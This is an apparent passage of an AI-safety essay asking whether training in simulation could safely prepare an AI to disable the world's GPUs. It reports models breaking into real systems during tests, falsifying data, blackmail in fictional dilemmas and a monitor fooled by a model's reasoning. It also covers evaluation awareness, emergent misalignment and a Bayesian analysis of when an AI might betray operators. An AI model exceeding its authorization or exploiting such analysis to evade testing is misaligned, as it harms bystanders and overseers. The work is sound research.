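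Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two successful models were given only a goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

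AISI used the range to test finished models, but it could also provide a training signal, because a program can check whether the AI has reached the goal and the operators can then reset the network. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost about $170,000. This is good evidence that an AI can use some of the relevant skills in simulation, at a price that allows a lot of practice. Training would still need a model that sometimes succeeds, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

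The test left out much of what would make the real event difficult. Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but no person or AI was defending the network. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results measure what the models can do, not what they would agree to do for the public. Success meant obtaining one administrator's credential, so the score did not depend on whether the AI damaged anything else.

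A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The range was a small network that AISI had designed and built with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security design, yet it still contained the error. If a developer had used the range for training, the reward would have reinforced any use the AI made of the error. A simulator of the whole world would probably contain many more such errors.

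Tests on simulated networks can show whether an AI exceeds its authorization, as well as how skilled it is. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software or services that the target relies on. A developer could penalize this behaviour in a simulator, which would give the AI at least some training signal for alignment without anyone suffering a real attack.

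### Testing a design instead of rehearsing the act

Jacob Cannell's 2022 LessWrong post *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes a different use of simulation. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a *simbox* is a sealed simulated world. The developer would use simboxes to find a general design for AI that cares about others, not to rehearse the GPU task.

In his proposal, agents built to a candidate design grow up in a simulated world, where they learn, cooperate and compete without knowing that it is a simulation. Eventually one of them gains decisive power and has to choose, for example, between giving up its own life to bring all the other agents back and ruling forever while they stay dead. Human judges who can inspect its thoughts score how well its choices served the others. The defeated agents can also help judge, by choosing which winner's world they would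 rather return to. Developers use the scores to improve the design, then run the worlds again.

The agents never receive these scores as rewards. Cannell argues that this avoids much of the usual problem of deception, because an agent that doesn't know about the judges has no reason to impress them. The protection is incomplete because developers who keep the highest-scoring designs will also keep any whose agents merely look altruistic. But this encourages deception less strongly than rewarding every convincing action would.

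The proposal largely avoids the problem of simulating the GPU task, because it doesn't need a map of the world's hardware or a model of its governments. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* led to an argument about whether this is enough. The *first critical try* is the first attempt at which failure is catastrophic and rules out another. A defender of simboxes compared the agent design tested in them to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The transformer works on text, video, music and the game of Go, and nobody had to test it on every news article first. The defender added that the human genome has hardly changed in 2,000 years, yet people care for each other about as well as they did then, though the world is very different. If a design produced altruistic agents in many varied simulations, it might do so in reality too. Simboxes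 would also let developers watch what an agent does after taking over its world, which they could never safely test outside.

This is the best answer to the objection that no simulator could reproduce the act, but the transformer comparison also shows the answer's weakness. The same design works for both text and Go, yet a network trained on text still has to learn Go. An AI with a well-tested design would likewise have to learn about the real world, and its values might turn out differently there. Cannell writes that such a system depends most of all on the environment it learns in. The human example is encouraging about ordinary life, but less so about decisive power, which people with the same genome have often abused.

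A critic in that discussion objected that even a perfect design has to be implemented correctly on the first critical try. The defender replied that this mostly means running the same code outside the simulation. That is a fair answer for the code, but it doesn't cover what the AI learns later. The critic also asked how capable the simulated agents would be. If they are weaker than the real AI, the tests may miss changes that come with greater ability. If they are just as capable, the developer must succeed in keeping them inside the simulation the first time. The defender answered that an agent can't escape from a simulation it doesn't know it is in.

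That answer depends on keeping the agents ignorant, so Cannell plans to restrict their knowledge. An agent in a world of magic and kingdoms may never come across the idea of a computer. Another reader worried that a simbox realistic enough to test alignment might also be easier to escape from. The GPU task makes this conflict worse because the AI has to know about chips, data centres, networks and the companies that train AI, and it could use that knowledge to work out that its world might be a simulation.

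## What if the AI can tell a rehearsal from the real event?

An AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation could undermine its training in two opposite ways. The AI might behave well in what it thinks is a test and differently in the real event, or it might mistake the real event for another drill and act with too little care. Both possibilities depend on *evaluation awareness*, an AI's ability to tell when someone is testing it.

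The first failure can happen even if the AI doesn't plan to deceive anyone. An AI might learn to spare hospitals only in simulations. It would earn the same reward in every rehearsal as an AI that had learned to spare them in the real event too, so the training could not favour the safer one.

### How well models recognize tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from ordinary use. They asked leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into the two groups. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of an AI using tools to carry out a task. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use, so guessing would give 0.5 and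 perfect sorting would give 1.

Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark from 746 transcripts. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether someone needed the output for a real task. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well for one model can do little better than chance for another. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers beat that developer's older ones. The exact rankings are less certain, because every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like ordinary use.

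These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted. To study the latter, researchers can look for unprompted remarks about testing in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7 per cent of samples at the high setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often suspected a test and Apollo had little time for its evaluation.

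A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity when it audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43 per cent of the audit's transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

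Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Researchers can *steer* a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity or removing one while it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking on tests, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted remarks about testing into models' reasoning or removed them and found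 at most small effects on the answers.

A model that no longer remarks on being tested may still recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell tests from ordinary use from the internal activity of each of six models. It also mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on testing so often. Anthropic had similar doubts about Claude Haiku 4.5. It withheld the full results of scenarios that invited the model to commit blackmail or murder because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation that extreme (quoted in Willison, 2025).

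Most of these studies compare averages over many runs, where a small difference between tests and ordinary use may be tolerable. The GPU task would happen only once, in a more extreme situation than any of those scenarios.

### When models took the real internet for part of an exercise

Something close to the second failure has already happened. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each model had to find secret information on a fictional company's system. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. They said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. As usual in such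 tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's public products.

| Model | What it took the real systems for | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database |
| An internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | Broke into an unrelated organization's system |
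| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's data |

Only the first two models described their surroundings as a simulation. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real, but the company had almost the same name as the fictional one, and the model assumed that it had permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but another error stopped the exit command from working.

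Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and when outside security companies installed its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. Yet the model could recognize real systems when it wasn't in the middle of the task. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of it the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1 per cent of the time.

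Anthropic also replayed the incident with altered evidence. Adding signs that the target was real when the model was about to commit to its plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went ahead stayed near 45 per cent. Stating outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 per cent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the plan 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if the model had taken three turns since.

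The internal research model seemed more cautious about doing real harm. It spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and later stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. Stopping was partly luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Opus 4.7 responded instead to whether it had permission. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, while more signs that the company was real made no difference.

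In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Its tools for reading internal activity gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond solving the exercise.

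The model's mistaken account could also have misled its overseers. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

This kind of harm can also happen without a configuration error. In a separate test, AISI's testers had enabled internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded that test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

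Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suggests that models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model treated reckless or dishonest behaviour as acceptable because it believed, correctly, that its surroundings were not real. Training for the GPU task would have the same weakness, because the belief that an episode is a rehearsal would be correct every time except in the real event, which comes too late to train on.

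### A million rehearsals and one real event

Bayes' rule shows how strongly an AI's experience of rehearsals could count against reality. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{rehearsal}\mid E)}{P(\text{real}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{rehearsal})}{P(\text{real})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{rehearsal})}{P(E\mid\text{real})}$$

where $E$ is the evidence in front of the AI. Suppose that the AI knows there will be a million rehearsals and one real event, and at first has no idea which one it is in. The odds are then a million to one for "rehearsal". If it sees something 1,000 times likelier in reality than in a rehearsal, the odds are still 1,000 to one for "rehearsal". If it sees something a billion times likelier in reality, they become 1,000 to one for "real".

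Weak clues can together reach a factor of a billion because their likelihood ratios multiply. Thirty independent clues would be enough if each were twice as likely in the real event as in a rehearsal. But clues are often related, and a simulator that gets one feature of a data centre right will probably get similar features right too.

What the AI should do depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Even if the odds are 1,000 to one that the event is a rehearsal, an AI whose goal is to avoid real harm should still be careful if the harm would be more than about 1,000 times as bad as the trouble of being careful. Shutting down hospitals would easily exceed that threshold. Mythos 5 did not reason this way. At one point during the replays, it estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2 per cent or less.

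The calculation is reversed for an AI that wants to betray its operators. At the same odds, betrayal is worthwhile only if the AI would gain more than 1,000 times as much in the real event as it would lose by trying in a rehearsal. Even then, the developer would probably get a warning, because evidence that is certain to appear in the real event and 1,000 times rarer in rehearsals would appear in about 1,000 of the million rehearsals, and the AI would attempt betrayal in those too. Evidence a billion times rarer in rehearsals would most likely appear in none of them. The stronger the evidence that an event is real, the less chance the developer has had to see how the AI responds to it.

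The developer could tell the AI when the real event begins, since a flat statement of that kind worked on Mythos 5. But the announcement is no longer evidence that the event is real if the developer also makes it in every rehearsal, and saving it for the real event tells a misaligned AI exactly when to stop pretending.

### Would a superintelligence be unsure?

Some AI researchers hope to make that uncertainty permanent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe the proposal in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence. A developer would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When the AI reached the real world, it might suspect that it was still in a simulation and hesitate to seize power.

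Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to tell a rehearsal from the real event by three kinds of clue. First, reality is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Second, reality responds in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI made a brilliant stock trade, people might respond with a billion trades over the next day, each with human intelligence behind it, and no operator could plausibly invent them all. Third, reality is a whole world built from simple physical laws, whereas a simulation looks more like a video game with an AI attached.

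They concede that the AI might still wonder about simulators beyond the real universe. But it would have no particular reason to think those simulators wanted it to be kind to people, so the thought would not restrain it.

Their argument is persuasive for an AI that is far more capable than people and has time to look around. The clue about computing power is especially strong, because a developer can't give a simulated world more working computers than the developer has. But the incidents show that an AI can have enough evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. A superintelligence may be less prone to biased reasoning, but an AI able to carry out the GPU task might not be superintelligent. The clue about responses would also arrive late. An AI could begin the real act believing it was a rehearsal, learn the truth only when the whole world reacted, and change its behaviour partway through.

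### Fake options and real ones

A developer who accepts that the final AI will recognize the real event might try to teach it restraint earlier, for example by convincing a weaker AI that it has the means to overpower its operators and training it not to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares object in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that this AI would differ from the final one because it would be weak enough to fall for the trick and its weapons would be fake. An AI that has only been told it has a weapon is in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands in detail how it works.

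This shows that the two situations differ, but not that the AI would behave differently in them. An official who turns down a fake bribe in a police sting might well turn down a real one. Still, the difference is hard to remove in the GPU task. To give the AI real options in a rehearsal, the developer would have to let it work out methods that could disable the world's chips, which would make the rehearsal itself dangerous.

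### Making rehearsals harder to recognize

The most realistic tests reuse real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra produce that turn while another AI imitated its tools. When a judge model compared each replay with the original, it mistook the replay for the original 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. The rate in the original work, which the earlier models had produced, was 0.76 per cent.

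Astra's replays received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the gap was slightly larger when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model seemed aware it was being tested. This is good evidence that realistic testing can measure alignment in ordinary work. But OpenAI had tens of thousands of real tasks to copy, while nobody has a real example of the GPU task.

Steering changes the model instead of the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add a particular kind of note to its code only when it believed it was being tested. Steering the model towards "this is ordinary use" made the notes less common, so the method can reveal behaviour that a model would otherwise keep for real users. The researchers already knew how the model behaved in ordinary use because they had trained that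 behaviour, but with the GPU task, nobody could confirm that a steered AI was behaving as it would in the real event. A pattern that represents "a real customer wants some code" might also have little to do with "I can now disable every data centre on Earth".

Making rehearsals indistinguishable from reality, as these methods try to do, also makes it easier for the AI to mistake reality for a rehearsal. An AI that behaved the same way whether or not it believed the task was real would avoid both failures. cheema calls this *evaluation invariance* and quotes Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which advises it "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

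Training can probably move models in this direction. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that taught it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for giving up. Its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The released version, which was trained on fewer of these exercises, scored 4.

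To test whether newer models had improved, Anthropic recreated the cybersecurity incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore can't tell from those runs how often either model would do the same on the real internet.

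## Would training on smaller or related tasks teach the right behaviour?

A developer could avoid some of the confusion between tests and reality by giving the AI real jobs that are small enough to be safe. If the job is to disable ten real machines that the developer owns, the AI would be right to treat it as real. Such a job is a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in during training for the one that matters.

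Proxy tasks help only if what the AI learns from them carries over to the real task. *Generalization* is how a trained system behaves in situations outside its training, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The cube-stacking arm performed well after a small shift, from seven cubes to ten, but much worse with thirty. The shift from ten machines to every GPU on Earth would be far larger.

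### What the possible tasks reward

The developer could train the separate skills that the act would need. The AI might practise recognizing GPUs in a list of equipment, working out which services depend on a given machine, or keeping a long job organized across many copies of itself. Programs can check the answers, so the developer could run millions of episodes. This would probably make the AI more capable, since practice on easier puzzles taught a small language model to solve the ten-path puzzle, which it had never solved before.

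But the reward depends only on whether each answer is right. An AI that can work out that a hospital relies on a certain machine could use that knowledge to spare the hospital or to cripple it. Training the skills separately also doesn't train the AI to combine them, and small failure rates at each step add up over a long job, much as a simulator's small errors do.

The developer could also have the AI practise the act itself on a small number of machines. Suppose the developer puts 100 of its own machines in a building, marks 40 of them, and rewards the AI for disabling those 40 and touching none of the others. The developer can then score the real outcome, including whether the AI spared the unmarked machines. This exercise also avoids the obstacles to practising on the world's GPUs. A mistake can disable at most 100 machines, outsiders have no reason to react, and the developer can bring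 in replacements before the next episode.

The exercise leaves out most of what makes the real act hard. Somebody knows where every machine is, nothing important depends on any of them, nobody fights back, and everyone affected has consented. The AI is also never in a position to overpower the people running the exercise.

Some exercises reward the AI for holding back. It might have to repair a machine when the quickest method would disrupt equipment that its instructions put off limits, or it might be ordered to stop halfway through a job that it could easily finish. Anthropic's extra exercises for Mythos 5 were of this type, and some rewarded the model only for giving up. A developer can run such exercises cheaply in thousands of different settings, but they don't include any order that the AI could successfully ignore. As long as the operators can cut the power, an AI with almost any goal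 has reason to obey them, so rewarding it for stopping doesn't distinguish an AI that accepts orders from one that has no better option.

A developer could give the AI a fake chance to overpower its operators and reward it for declining. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects such training to produce local patches that would break in a much smarter system. He compares training an AI to accept correction with getting a system that has learned arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on problems like those in training, but it conflicts with everything else the system knows about addition. The comparison fits an AI that values one outcome above everything else, but fits less well if training can give an AI its own reasons to accept human control.

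### Why one training record fits several goals

An AI could get a perfect score on all of these exercises and still have learned the wrong goal. The standard demonstration is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The layout changed from level to level, so the agent had to learn to run and jump properly instead of memorizing a route. But during training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

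The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

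The final score can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent crossing a level will sometimes run into the coin by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

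The formula for learning from reward shows why training did not correct the agent. Let $R$ be the intended reward, for touching the coin, and let $R'$ be a different one, for reaching the right-hand end. In training, every episode $\tau$ earned the same total under both. The policy gradient depends on the reward only through that total, so

$$R(\tau)=R'(\tau)\ \text{ for every training episode } \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta J_R(\theta)=\nabla_\theta J_{R'}(\theta)$$

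Rewarding the agent for reaching the end instead of the coin would have produced the same updates and the same finished agent. The agent learned whichever goal the network picked up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. For example, an agent can make progress to the right at every step but reaches the coin only once.

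In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem. Nothing in its training made that the wrong choice, because the training would have been the same whether the researchers wanted an agent that finds lines or one that finds yellow things.

In a third experiment, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although many of the keys were now useless. In the GPU task, access to other people's systems would be like the keys because it would help in every training exercise. An AI that kept collecting access after the job was done would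 be very hard to stop.

The rehearsal with 100 machines could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer switches off the protection on the 40 marked machines, because it wants the AI to disable them, and leaves the other 60 protected. The AI might learn to disable the marked machines, or whatever the operator can't defend.

| Machine | "Disable the marked machines" | "Disable whatever the operator cannot defend" |
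|---|---|---|
| Marked and undefended | Disables it | Disables it |
| Unmarked and defended | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Unmarked and undefended | Leaves it alone | Disables it |
| Marked and defended | Disables it | Leaves it alone |

Training includes only the cases in the first two rows, so both rules earn a perfect score. Many machines outside training are like those in the third row, including some in hospitals.

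A developer who notices the problem can fix it by leaving some unmarked machines undefended and protecting some of the marked ones, so that the two rules earn different rewards. The CoinRun results suggest that a small amount of such variation can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Sometimes more variation is needed. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

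However, the developer has to think of each wrong rule before designing an exercise to penalize it. The AI might also have learned to disable whatever is in that building, or whatever has no users who would complain. No safe exercise can penalize a rule such as "spare the unmarked machines while somebody can stop me", because the operators can stop the AI in every safe exercise.

Another difficulty is that nobody will have marked the world's GPUs. The AI would have to work out what its operators would have marked, relying on an idea of their purpose that the exercises have never tested directly.

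### Whether skill carries further than restraint

In CoinRun, the skill of getting through a level carried over, but the goal did not. Yudkowsky thinks this will be the general pattern. In *AGI Ruin*, he gives several reasons for his claim that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far".

He starts by observing that training an AI hard on an exact reward does not make that reward the AI's goal. His example is human evolution. For a very long time, natural selection shaped human brains by the simple standard of who left more descendants. Yet people care about food, love and many other things that used to go along with having descendants, and they invented contraception once they had the technology.

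Yudkowsky then argues that beliefs get corrected in a way that goals don't. There is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, and an AI with a wrong answer will make wrong predictions, so "reality hits back", as he puts it. Nothing similar happens to an AI whose goal fits every training case but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. In the GPU task, if the AI is wrong about how to disable a certain chip, the chip keeps running and the AI can see its mistake. But if it doesn't care about the hospital next door, it will shut down the hospital's computers and notice nothing wrong.

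His last reason is that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. People used the same way of thinking to hunt and to reach the Moon, which is why skills extend so far beyond the tasks they were learned on. He sees no equally simple core to alignment that training would produce on its own.

The argument about feedback seems right, and it applies even to an AI that is already performing the real act. The comparison with evolution is weaker. Unlike natural selection, a developer can look for misleading coincidences in the training environment and remove them, for example by moving the coin. A modern language model has also read countless human explanations of why one should not harm bystanders, whereas natural selection gave organisms no explanation of why descendants mattered. Yudkowsky anticipates such objections and replies that evolution is the only known case in which an outside optimization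 process has produced general intelligence, and that its goal failed to carry over. That was a fair point in 2022, but language models are now general enough to provide evidence too.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct its older models, which sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. An AI facing shutdown, for example, might blackmail the engineer responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

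They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When they changed the examples so that the AI also thought through its ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

In a very different set of examples, a person faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice, with no temptation of its own. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the close imitations. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour, whereas Kutasov and colleagues say that training on imitations of the test did not reduce misalignment on such audits. The quality of the reasoning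 was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

These results count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because restraint learned in conversation carried over to situations where the model had to act. They also suggest that rehearsing on marked machines may be the wrong way to teach restraint, because closely imitating the task and rewarding the correct action resembles the method that worked worst for Kutasov and colleagues. A developer might do better to teach the AI why hospitals matter and why operators need to be able to stop it, using examples unrelated to GPUs.

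The improvement may not last if the developer then trains the AI heavily on something else. Kutasov and colleagues found that it lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that training were meant to make the model harmless, whereas an AI for the GPU task would need a great deal of practice at disabling things. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But according to Anthropic's summary of the work, nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

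Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on ethical advice. Kutasov and colleagues also saw training generalize poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

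The evidence shows that alignment can carry over to very different tasks when developers teach it well, but they can't yet count on this. The largest difference anyone has measured is between training on giving advice and being tested on acting in a fictional office drama. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action, and that no current model is capable enough for a fault like blackmail to be catastrophic.

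### Whether a reward for destruction could spread

The exercises on marked machines might also teach the AI unintended behaviour. They would reward it thousands of times for breaking things, and training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in general.

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original experiment and adds new ones. In the original, the researchers trained language models on examples in which an AI responded to coding requests with code that contained security holes, without telling the user. Afterwards the models gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions about 20 per cent of the time,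 and 65 per cent of the time when the wording resembled a programming task.

The same code had no such effect if the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also notes this exception. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model that learns to secretly give customers unsafe code becomes more like a malicious assistant in other ways too, because only a malicious assistant would do this. A helpful assistant might well write unsafe code for a teacher.

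In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training removed the misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but, as Dubiński and colleagues recount, up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted on its own. Telling the models in the training instructions that cheating was allowed worked much better. They still learned to cheat, but the spread to other behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic began using this method to train its public models.

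Neither study tested authorized destruction. Writing unsafe code for an unsuspecting customer betrays the customer, and cheating on a training task defeats its purpose, whereas an AI that disables marked machines is doing what their owner asked. By Betley and colleagues' explanation, that should be closer to the harmless case of writing unsafe code for a security class. If the developer states plainly in every exercise that it owns the machines and that the AI has permission to disable them, rewarding the AI for doing so might not affect its other behaviour at all.

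However, the permission can bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues retested models that seemed to have avoided emergent misalignment, using questions that contained reminders of the training. GPT-4.1, trained on the unsafe code for teachers, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a remark about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

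Even an instruction against the behaviour could act as a reminder. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to excuse the answers. Without any instruction, the models almost never said that they were Hitler. With the same instruction they nearly always did, and some also did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

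These experiments used small sets of examples rather than reinforcement learning, and the effect was weaker when the training was more like Anthropic's. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. With that instruction in place, 21.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the false answers used in training came from another model, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped a different model.

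For the GPU task, the worrying reminder would be the statement of permission, which would appear in every exercise and again at the start of the decisive deployment. The AI could then seem well behaved in every ordinary conversation and become less trustworthy when its operators authorized it to act. Dubiński and colleagues warn that people who don't know about the bad examples in a model's training are unlikely to guess what will trigger bad behaviour. But this developer would know which words it had used, so it could put them in front of thousands of unrelated questions and look for changes in the answers.

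The permission also creates a different problem, because it would be false in the real event. The developer can truthfully say that it owns the machines in the exercise, but it doesn't own the world's GPUs. An AI that learned "disable machines when their owner agrees" and one that learned "disable whatever my operators mark" would earn the same reward in every rehearsal, but only the second would go ahead with the real act. Good training in restraint could make the first more likely. The most effective set of instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used to produce their examples of refusal described an AI "deeply opposed to deception or deviating from established guidelines and regulations". If that attitude carried over as well as they hope, the AI might refuse to burn anyone's GPUs.

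## Why does good behaviour in training not verify the one real deployment?

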